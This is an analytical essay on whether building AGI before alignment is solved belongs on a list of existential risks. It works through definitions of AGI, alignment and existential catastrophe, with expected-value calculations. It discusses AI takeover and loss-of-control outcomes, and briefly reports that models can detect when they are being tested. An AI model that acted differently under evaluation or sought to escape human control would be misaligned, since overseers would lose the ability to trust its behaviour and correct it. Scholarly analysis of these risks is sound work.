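# Whether Inventing AGI Before Alignment Is Solved Counts as an Existential Risk

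## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a chance of an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of its potential. Researchers who list existential risks often include AGI alongside asteroids, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, usually specifying that the danger comes from inventing it before anyone has solved the alignment problem. That problem is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected intelligent machines eventually to take control. Whether inventing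 AGI before alignment is solved belongs on a list of existential risks depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what the words mean.

### AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

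Later definitions of AGI differ widely in how much they require. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It measures this using ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a harder "Einstein test", described in 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. The test gives a system only the science known before 1901 and requires it to work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accepted a much lower standard. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he once counted as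 AGI an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the yardstick, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Even if that is right, a system is dangerous if it can get its way against human opposition, and it might be able to do that while failing some tests of human cognitive ability. Vold and Harris accordingly begin their argument with a system that has a decisive strategic advantage over all other forms of intelligence. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, writes about superintelligence, AI that is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task. AGI is a lower bar than either, so anyone who calls AGI an existential risk needs to explain how it would lead to one of these systems,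 or why it could be an existential risk without doing so.

As of late 2026, people disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man tied his claim to a definition or a test. In November, an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. Earlier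 in the year, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had answered a similar claim in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that success on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence. Forecasts vary just as widely. Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal in October that AGI is two to three years away; he had said three to five at the start of the year, and five to ten for a long time before that. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, thinks that even superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), while Marcus says he has been hearing for 25 years that the remaining problems will be solved next year. These disagreements are partly about AI itself and partly just about what counts as AGI.

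### Alignment and unaligned AGI

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the alignment problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. "Alignment" now covers aims that differ widely in ambition. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) starts with task reliability, which means that a system dependably does the jobs its users give it. The paper contrasts this with the alignment of a general system, whose many abilities have to work together toward a specific goal. A program that garbles a translation is misaligned by the standard of task reliability, but nobody would call it an existential risk.

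The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines misalignment more broadly, as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The humans in question may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Unaligned AGI, then, is AGI whose goals or behaviour differ in important ways from what people intend.

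The question is about misalignment, which is a separate problem from misuse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives both as common categories of risk, along with structural risks, which arise from the way a technology changes the politics and institutions around it. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to do so, it is doing what its designers wanted, and Carlsmith declines to say that it has "gone rogue". A list of existential risks that covers dictators with obedient AGI needs a separate entry for them.

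Harm alone also does not show that a system was misaligned. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later did severe damage to society, somebody judging only by consequences could call the same system misaligned. By that standard, any AI that ruins the world counts as unaligned, so "unaligned AGI could ruin the world" is true by definition and useless as a warning. To make it a substantive claim, one has to define the intended behaviour before looking at the outcome.

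### What "solved" could mean

The strictest reading of "solved" is a proof that a method will keep any system aligned in every situation. Großmann argues that there will be no such general guarantee, based on results about how hard it is to check whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input. For simple feed-forward networks the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known procedure solves it efficiently in every case as the networks grow. For architectures that can run any computation it is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can always answer correctly. Testing cannot provide the guarantee either, because a finite number of observations cannot generally certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. These are all worst-case results, and Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.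 But if "solved" means a general proof and he is right, any AGI will be built before alignment is solved, so the condition excludes nothing and the list entry covers the same cases as "AGI" alone.

On a second reading, solving alignment means having a method that works in practice on the systems people actually build. Carlsmith's definition is of this kind, though he frames it for superintelligence. He considers the problem solved when people have avoided losing control, have built superintelligent AI agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial capabilities, which gives people access to the main benefits of superintelligence. He deliberately does not require safety to hold for the most powerful systems physically possible, to put developers at no disadvantage against reckless competitors, or to last forever or even for the first few decades. Nor does he require AIs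 to fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. Someone could therefore solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense, and a less careful rival's AI could still cause a disaster.

Read literally, this definition also implies that nobody could solve alignment before inventing AGI, because building the system is part of solving the problem. A looser, more sensible reading of "before alignment is solved" is that when the system first runs, its builders have no method that will in fact keep it doing what they intend.

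Third, "solved" could mean that developers have enough evidence to justify deployment. Engineers in other safety-critical fields work to this standard, usually by making a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Somebody has to choose what level of risk is acceptable. The evidence can also be misleading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy. An AGI with a flawed safety case is as dangerous as one with none. This is a reason to prefer the practical reading when discussing how the system will behave, and to keep the evidential one for arguments about who may deploy what.

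### A technology, a condition, an event and an outcome

AGI is a technology, and unsolved alignment is a condition that may or may not hold when someone invents it. An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems, against human wishes, gain control of the decisions that settle humanity's future. Extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential is an outcome. People who list threats often mix these categories. Vold and Harris's examples of threats that humanity has created include climate change and biodiversity loss, which are processes, biological warfare, which is a kind of act, and artificial intelligence, which is a technology.

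Mixing up the four causes problems because one does not always lead to the next. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed since 1945 without a full-scale nuclear war. Vold and Harris report that experts think even such a war would be fairly unlikely to end in extinction, partly because the explosions would not reach everyone. Extinction would require the survivors to die over years from uninhabitable land and a scarcity of essential resources.

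The same gaps exist for AI. Carlsmith describes a world in which people have "handled" the alignment problem without solving it. They have kept control of superintelligent agents but can safely use them only for limited work such as mathematical research. In that world, AGI exists and alignment is unsolved, but no takeover has happened. A takeover need not mean extinction either. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even when humans cannot regain control, the result might be a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that people could lose control in many ways without misalignment.

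"Event" is a slightly misleading word. Carlsmith prefers "loss of control" to "takeover" because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AIs with different aims could escape human control separately, keep competing with one another, and still end up together holding all the power.

"Inventing AGI before alignment is solved" describes an activity and a condition without specifying any resulting harm, just as "driving without working brakes" doesn't specify a crash or a death. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk factor as a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. By these definitions, inventing AGI is a hazard and unsolved alignment is a risk factor.

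### Two probabilities

Loose wording causes the most confusion when a claim includes a number. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives an example from a paper on pandemics, whose writers assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". A risk is already a chance, so readers have to guess whether the figure is the chance of causing extinction or the chance of creating a risk of extinction.

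With AGI the usual confusion is between the chance of catastrophe *if* somebody builds it with alignment unsolved and the chance of catastrophe this century by that route. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody builds such an AGI this century, and a 20% chance that an existential catastrophe follows within the century if they do. Then:

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(built) × P(catastrophe | built) = 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

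If there is a 30% chance that AGI is built this century before alignment is solved, and a 20% chance that such an AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, the overall probability of such a catastrophe is 6%. (These numbers are invented; researchers disagree widely about the real ones.) Someone who accepts the 20% but thinks the chance of such an AGI being built is 90% gets 18% overall. The two estimates of the overall risk differ threefold even though both people agree on how dangerous unaligned AGI is.

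The 30% might be the product of a 60% chance that AGI arrives this century and a 50% chance that alignment is still unsolved when it does. Progress in alignment research would lower the 50%, while a ban on AGI would lower the 60%. The total chance of existential catastrophe is higher than 6%, since engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the misuse of well-aligned AI would all add to it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, dates a slow catastrophe from its point of no return, so a takeover in 2090 that led to extinction in 2150 would count towards this century's figure.

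The conditional estimate also depends on the definition of AGI. With a bar as low as Huang's billion-dollar app, one might say that AGI has already been built with alignment unsolved, and put the first factor at 100%. Changing the definition doesn't make the world more dangerous, and if the overall chance is still 6%, the conditional chance must fall from 20% to 6%. A conditional estimate is therefore nearly useless without a definition of AGI.

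### Three tests for an entry

An item belongs on a list of existential risks if it passes three tests.

Scholars dispute how bad and how permanent an outcome must be to count as an existential catastrophe, but all their definitions exclude some terrible outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, treats the thinning of the ozone layer as a global catastrophic risk, one that could do very serious harm worldwide without being existential.

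There must also be a credible path from the item to that outcome. The path must be more than logically possible, but it doesn't need a precise probability. Vold and Harris point out that existential catastrophes have no precedent, so the arguments for them must be theoretical. They assign no probabilities and try only to separate scenarios that deserve attention from science fiction. For AGI, the path depends on several claims, each of which can be disputed: that someone will build it, that it will be unaligned, that it could overpower human resistance, and that humanity would not recover.

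Finally, the entry has to be a sensible unit, specific enough that a reader knows what to watch for or prevent, and separate enough from other entries to avoid double counting. "Human extinction" trivially passes the other tests but fails this one, because it is the outcome the listed items are supposed to lead to. A list with separate entries for AGI, AI takeover and the end of human control would count much the same danger three times. "Alignment is unsolved" is a poor entry on its own because it was also true in 1960, when there was nothing to align. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs easily passes all three tests, which is probably why it is such a common example.

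Passing these tests does not settle how much attention a risk deserves, which depends on its overall probability, what anyone can do about it, what that would require, and who is already working on it. Bengio and colleagues describe a risk register, the list organisations keep for managing their risks, as recording each risk's priority, owner and mitigation plan. A risk could be on the register but have a low priority. A risk that fails the tests may still be important. Convergence Analysis uses "non-existential" for lasting damage that destroys only part of humanity's potential, and warns that the label does not mean "not important".

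## What makes a catastrophe existential

### Extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction, and United States law defines existential risk this way. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like this definition because it is easy to understand and draws a natural line. But Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. It also shouldn't count as a catastrophe if Homo sapiens evolves into another species, or if everyone has moved to other planets by the time Earth becomes uninhabitable. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", where "sentient" means able to feel things such as pleasure and pain. Under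 this definition, the replacement of humans by sentient AI might not be a catastrophe at all.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a case in which even the repaired definition gives the wrong answer. A totalitarian regime takes control of the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that nobody can farm for decades, and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. But humanity had little left to lose by then, because the regime had done most of the damage when it took power. Greaves adds cases that need not involve early extinction. A nuclear war could leave a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again, or climate change could permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support.

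Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means. Many people confuse it with existential risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, adopts a broader definition of existential risk but uses the terms interchangeably because it only covers scenarios related to extinction. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain that the media repeatedly report Toby Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as an estimate for extinction.

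### Loss of potential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and existential risks are those that are both global and "terminal". IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that "terminal" doesn't have its dictionary meaning here, because some terminal events are survivable. For a single person, Bostrom counts death, severe and permanent brain damage, and a lifetime in prison as terminal. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover.

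Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised this definition slightly. Extinction now has to be premature, and the alternative is the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". He also sorted the possible outcomes by technological maturity, which is roughly the point where economic productivity and control over nature are near their feasible maximum. Four outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it, reach it in a way that is dismal and impossible to put right, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. If humanity achieved much of what it could and then died out with the universe, that would be an "existential success".

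This definition correctly dates the catastrophe in the supervolcano story to the regime's takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the kind of event people should try to prevent. If it is one, and humanity does escape, we have to explain how a permanent loss of potential turned out to be temporary. The definition runs into this problem because it treats a loss as either permanent or not, even though the chance of recovery is a matter of degree.

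Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction, which destroys all of that potential. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord also includes nearly complete destruction, for instance where "some remote chance of recovery" remains. The regime with a slight chance of escape can therefore count. However, he deliberately leaves the thresholds vague and doesn't say whether a 1% or 10% chance is remote.

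In the Future of Life Institute's interview about *The Precipice*, Ord describes potential as "the value of the best realistically realizable worlds available to us". Read literally, this doesn't fit the escape case well. If escape is realistic, the best realistic world is still the one where people escape and flourish, so the regime has destroyed no potential.

A catastrophe in this sense can happen without anyone suffering at the time. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's example of humanity irrevocably giving up further technological progress, which he compares to parents deciding not to educate their child. The long-term loss might be enormous. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that under this terminology, a civilisation that lived happily on Earth until the sun died but never spread through the universe would have suffered an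 existential catastrophe. That is a strange use of "existential", since the civilisation survived and lived well for as long as the sun lasted. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word but keeps it for continuity, and says that anyone who picks a different word will still have to define the concept.

### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it wipes out a large fraction of expected value. "Value" is whatever people care about, and the expected value of the future is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. By this definition, when the regime with a slight chance of escape takes over, the takeover is an existential catastrophe because most of the expected value disappears. If escape later becomes impossible, most of the remaining expected value disappears too, which is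 a second existential catastrophe. If people do escape, expected value rises sharply, which they call an existential "eucatastrophe", borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

One could avoid probabilities by judging events only in hindsight, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that actually causes the loss of most of the future's value. People living under the new regime could not be certain whether the takeover had been one, but they could say that it probably had. Greaves thinks this definition is reasonable but has one odd consequence. Suppose someone helps a stranger across a road, and the small delay affects who meets whom and therefore which people are born. If this leads to a permanent global dictatorship a century later, helping the stranger was apparently an existential catastrophe.

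Most of the harm of human extinction lies outside the event itself, in the loss of all the good lives that would have come later. So counting only the harm contained in an event would exclude helping someone across a road, but it would also exclude extinction, the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. Another reply is that the consequences have to be reasonably predictable. Greaves thinks that anyone who says this has nearly switched to judging events beforehand, and might as well use expected value.

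She then considers three readings of "potential". If it means the best future that remains possible, hardly anything can destroy it. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. A more serious example is a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, under which the best future is very unlikely but still possible. Ord presumably included "realistically" to exclude things like quantum fluctuations. But Greaves argues that a possibility is realistic only if its probability is high enough, and once probabilities matter, it is natural to use expected value.

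Potential might instead mean how well we would expect things to go if humanity acted in the best possible way. But many existential catastrophes would happen because people act badly, so this definition leaves out permanent dictatorships, which the concept of existential catastrophe should cover.

The remaining reading is that potential is expected value, which would make definitions like Bostrom's and Ord's equivalent to the one based on expected value. Greaves accepts this reading and concludes that dropping the word "potential" from the official definition would make it less confusing.

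### The test and its causal reading

Her test can be written as follows. An event C is an existential catastrophe if:

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given immediate extinction)]

V is value, and E(V) is its expected value given present evidence. The left side is how much expected value C would destroy. The part in square brackets is what humanity's future is worth, measured as the value that would be lost if everyone died immediately and painlessly. The formula subtracts the value that would remain after extinction because the universe might contain good things unrelated to us, such as happy aliens in a distant galaxy. If those aliens were worth 1,000 and humanity's future 60, then without the subtraction, extinction would look like a loss of less than 6% of all value.

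α (alpha) is the fraction of the future that has to be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential. Greaves suggests that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable choices. She doesn't think there is a correct figure, since "existential catastrophe" is a vague concept and its definition should be vague where the concept is.

The word "given" is harder to interpret than it looks. In ordinary probability theory, you calculate the expected value given C by discarding every possibility in which C doesn't happen and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Greaves has an example in which this goes wrong. A dictatorship has taken over the world and, thanks to powerful AI, can never be overthrown. At first only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else remains hopeful until the public finds out.

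Suppose that before the discovery people reasonably thought the regime had a 10% chance of being permanent. Conditional on the discovery, in the ordinary sense, that chance rises to nearly 100% and the expected value of the future collapses, so the discovery passes the test for an existential catastrophe. But the dictators had already ruined humanity's prospects, and the discovery only revealed this to the public.

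Greaves therefore prefers a causal reading, using an operation called counterfactual imaging. One asks what would happen if C occurred, holding fixed everything that C doesn't cause. Finding evidence of a permanent dictatorship doesn't make a dictatorship permanent, so the 10% stays at 10%, and in most of the imagined cases the public has found misleading evidence. Only the takeover passes the test. The same reasoning applies to discoveries about AI. If a company learned that nobody could switch off a system it had already deployed, this would be terrible news, but any catastrophe would have happened at deployment.

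She admits that the ordinary reading is tolerable, because it wouldn't lead anyone to waste resources on preventing discoveries. The causal reading also leaves one problem unsolved. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everybody has known about it since, the probabilities in 2023 already reflect it, so the test shows no further loss. She suggests using the probabilities that people had before the dictatorship began.

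### Permanence

The test as written doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life goes back to normal. With enough victims, this would reduce expected value as much as extinction, so it would pass the test even though humanity recovers fully. She thinks it may be sensible to exclude such cases, mainly because none of the catastrophes people worry about look like this. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as one that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

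Adding "permanent" brings back the puzzle about the regime with a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so it seems the takeover wasn't an existential catastrophe. The best solution is probably to read "permanent" as "expected to last". The takeover then counts even if people later escape, while the sadist's damage doesn't, since everyone knows it will stop.

Arepo would rather drop the permanence criterion. On this view, permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship are bad mainly because they keep humanity on Earth until something kills it, so they count as premature extinction. And if "unrecoverable" only means that recovery is unlikely, some pessimistic estimates imply that humanity is already in an unrecoverable state. This is a good reason to state probabilities rather than rely on the label, but a less convincing reason to call every collapse or dictatorship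 extinction, because a bad regime could also spread through the universe and last as long as anything does. Arepo recognises this exception but thinks "existential" is the wrong word for it.

### A worked example

Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and the expected value of humanity's future is now 60. The units are arbitrary and all the numbers are invented. An AI takeover that left a future worth 3 would destroy 57 of the 60, or 95%. If α is 90%, the threshold is a loss of 54, so the takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived it.

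Now consider an invention that has a 20% chance of causing that takeover and otherwise leaves the future as it was:

0.20 × 3 + 0.80 × 60 = 48.6

This is a loss of 11.4, or 19%, which fails the test whether α is 90% or 50%. The invention is therefore not an existential catastrophe, but it carries an existential risk because it has a 20% chance of causing one. People who say that inventing AGI with alignment unsolved "is an existential risk" usually mean this, so the invention's failure to meet the test doesn't contradict them.

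If the chance of takeover is 95%, the sum changes:

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 60 = 5.85

The loss is now 54.15, or just over 90%, so the invention narrowly counts as an existential catastrophe before any takeover has happened, even though there is a 5% chance that everything will be fine. With α at 90%, the invention qualifies when the chance of takeover exceeds about 94.7%. With α at 50%, anything above about 53% is enough. For someone who thinks that unaligned AGI would probably take over, but isn't nearly certain, whether the invention qualifies therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of α. The takeover itself qualifies at either value because it involves a 95% loss.

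So far the invention has had no benefits, which is unrealistic. Suppose that AGI would raise the value of the future to 90 if it turned out to be safe:

0.20 × 3 + 0.80 × 90 = 72.6

Expected value rises from 60 to 72.6, despite a one in five chance of existential catastrophe. With these numbers, the gamble increases expected value as long as the chance of takeover is below about 34%. An existential risk can therefore be worth taking, at least for somebody who cares only about expected value, so the benefits of AGI can be large even if it poses an existential risk.

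### Choosing the baseline

The last calculation compares building AGI now with a future worth 60, so it doesn't show that people should go ahead and build it. They could also wait. If solving alignment first would cut the chance of takeover from 20% to 2%, and the delay had no downside, the expected value would be 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 90 = 88.26. The expected value of building AGI early is about 15.7 lower than that. Whether building it early is a gain or a loss therefore depends on the alternative. Since the question is about inventing AGI before alignment is solved, inventing it afterwards seems like the more relevant comparison.

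A second problem is that the expected value of the future already includes whatever dangers people expect. Suppose everyone now thinks the takeover is 95% likely, and the future is worth 60 if it doesn't happen. The future's expected value is then 5.85. When the takeover comes, expected value falls to 3, a loss of about 49%, which fails the test even with α at 50%. So the more confident people are that AI will take over, the less catastrophic the takeover is by this definition. Greaves makes the general point that a bad outcome already close to certain is close to being the status quo, and so won't count as an existential catastrophe.

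This result seems wrong. One could avoid it by using the probabilities from before the takeover became likely, much as she suggests for catastrophes that have already happened. Or one could return to potential and compare the takeover with what humanity could realistically have achieved. If the value of that achievement is 60, the takeover destroys 95% of it, however likely the takeover was. So potential and expected value are not quite interchangeable here, which is some reason to favor Ord's version.

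The drawback of defining existential catastrophe by lost potential is that missed opportunities count as catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom's definition uses the most optimistic future people could reach as the point of comparison, so failing to achieve something wonderful is itself catastrophic. Suppose that safe AGI could make the future worth 1,000. A permanent ban on AGI that left humanity at 60 would then destroy 94% of its potential and be an existential catastrophe, even though everyone carried on as before. Under the expected-value test, the loss from the ban is only as large as the gain people already expected from AGI.

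The test also depends on extinction being a great loss, because extinction is its benchmark. Greaves notes that some philosophers deny that it would be. They may think that there is no reason to create more happy people, that preventing suffering matters far more than happiness, or that humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better without humans. For someone who thinks the future is worth less than extinction, the right side of the inequality is negative, and an event that makes no difference passes the test. Such a person needs a different benchmark, and might still want one, since people who disagree about extinction can agree that permanent global tyranny would be terrible.

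### How likely the outcome has to be

Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the people building the bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still calls the detonation the first man-made existential risk. He argues that a risk exists if there is some subjective probability of disaster given what is known at the time, because people have to base their decisions on that probability. He later compares this to a cave that is unsafe to enter because, for all you know, it might contain a hungry lion, even if it is in fact empty.

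If this is right, critics can show that AGI poses no existential risk today only with current evidence that it will be harmless, not by saying that it might be. This conclusion depends on the kind of probability involved. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they mean objective probabilities. The objective chance that the atomic test would ignite the atmosphere was zero, so in their sense the test would seem to have carried no existential risk. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, roughly the degrees of confidence that a person's evidence supports, and accepts that people with different evidence can then reach different verdicts about the same event. Evidential probabilities are more useful for decisions about a technology that doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows the objective ones.

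But "some subjective probability" is a very weak requirement. Helping somebody across a road has some probability of leading to a permanent dictatorship. Greaves notes that not helping them is just as likely to do so, for equally unpredictable reasons. This suggests that, at a minimum, there should be a reason to think the event makes catastrophe more likely than it would otherwise be. The atomic test met this requirement because a specific mechanism for catastrophe could operate only if the bomb went off.

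In practice Bostrom demands more than this. He leaves supernovae, solar flares and supervolcanoes off his list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct because they seem too unlikely to cause extinction. Yet he includes nuclear war, saying it is enough that "we can't be sure that it wouldn't" exterminate humankind. He doesn't give a probability threshold. Cremer and Kemp criticize this omission, asking how probable an outcome must be for a risk to count as existential, and how severe and permanent the loss must be. They conclude that the definitions are too ambiguous for a rigorous, replicable assessment.

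A tiny estimate might not settle the matter either, because, as Bostrom points out, the analysis behind it could be wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster if it does. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times higher than the calculation suggested. This is a good reply to someone extremely confident that AGI is safe, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. A one in 100,000 chance of extinction would reduce the value of the future in the earlier example from 60 to 59.9994. That is technically an existential risk, but whether it belongs on a list depends on how many other risks are about as likely.

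### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp's deeper objection is that these definitions tacitly rely on a moral outlook that most people don't share. They call it the techno-utopian approach and say it has three parts. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. Strong longtermism, as they describe it, is the view that in some situations people may be obliged to choose whatever is expected to be best for the long-run future.

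Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, because humanity never reaches technological maturity in either case. They think many people would find it absurd to treat the two as morally equivalent, and they are surely right. Bostrom's definition doesn't strictly imply that the two are equally bad, but he does describe his non-extinction categories as comparable in seriousness to extinction.

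Cremer and Kemp argue that a definition can carry hidden values even if it leaves "value" or "potential" open for readers to fill in. When Ord describes humanity's potential, he gives a lot of space to settling the stars, and a reader may absorb his values without noticing. Cremer and Kemp also find his plan circular. He wants humanity to make itself safe from existential risks first and only then to reflect at length on what its potential is, but people can't tell whether they are safe from the destruction of their potential without some idea of what it is. The point is weaker for dangers that would close off nearly every good option than for less severe ones, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that most people would presumably agree about avoiding extinction.

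They propose separating the science from the ethics. Researchers would study what makes extinction or global catastrophe more likely, and a separate discussion, involving far more people, would address which futures are good. They also consider "Is this an existential risk?" a naive question, and would rather ask how much a process or event adds to the overall likelihood of extinction. For AGI, this would at least produce a clearer question, but it would ignore a takeover that people survived.

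Greaves isn't convinced that a purely descriptive definition, one that uses no words like "value" or "desirable", would be useful, though it might seem to offer the same advantages without that drawback. She reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that it might be, for example in scientific settings where people discourage explicit value judgements. She observes that the only purely descriptive definition anyone has proposed is premature extinction, which is too narrow. She does think it can help to make a definition *more* descriptive by replacing some of the evaluative language with a description of the cases that seem most important in practice, as her permanence condition does.

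Defining existential catastrophe in purely descriptive terms would make disagreements easier to locate, but the definition would still depend on values. Bostrom notes that two of his four categories, extinction and permanent stagnation, are already purely descriptive. Permanent stagnation includes even a peaceful billion years, so the part of his scheme that critics find most objectionable contains no evaluative words. Bostrom used his values to decide that stagnation belonged on the list. With AGI, one could list outcomes such as "humans die out" and "AI systems take control and humans never regain it", and people with very different moral views could agree on whether each had happened. They might still disagree about which to include. Somebody who would be glad to see happy machines inherit the world might well leave out the AI takeover, and a few philosophers would even have doubts about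 including human extinction.

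## Which outcomes of an AI takeover would qualify

An AI takeover could leave the world in very different states, and only some of them are existential catastrophes under every definition. Five outcomes cover most of the disagreement:

- Barren world: humans die out and the AI creates nothing of value.
- Succession: humans die out, but the AI, or beings it creates, live valuable lives.
- Subjection: humans survive without power and in poor conditions.
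- Comfort: humans live well, but control only a tiny share of the resources they could otherwise have reached.
- Mass suffering: humans or other minds suffer on a vast scale.

Whether AI systems seize power in a week or acquire it over decades does not affect which outcomes qualify. Each outcome below is permanent unless stated otherwise. In each case, people would have kept control without the takeover and had a future worth 60, in the invented units of the earlier example.

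### Who counts as humanity

The simplest definition of humanity is all living members of *Homo sapiens*. Under this definition, humanity goes extinct when the last person dies. Writers on existential risk often mean something broader. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" and argues that we have no reason to think a biological species is what we value. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, he adds that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them.

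These definitions give different results when applied to AI. An AI that could take over the world would be intelligent and come from Earth, so by Bostrom's definition, humanity survives even if the AI kills every human being and then makes paperclips forever. That isn't extinction in his sense, but he can still call it an existential catastrophe because it destroys the potential for desirable development. Ord's criterion of moral agency is harder to meet, because an AI might understand moral arguments without being moved by them.

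Convergence Analysis prefers the phrase "humanity or its descendants" to "Earth-originating intelligent life". If people died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, that species would be Earth-originating intelligent life, but Bostrom has written that its fate wouldn't strictly be part of humanity's future. AI has a closer connection to us because people built it, but it is less clear whether a machine that wiped out its makers would be their descendant in any sense that matters.

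Greaves's revised definition already allows that sentient AI could replace us without this being an existential catastrophe. She adds that the AI itself might not need to be sentient. If it felt nothing but created large numbers of other beings with good lives, the outcome need not be an existential catastrophe, because on her account what fundamentally matters is that many beings live well throughout the long future.

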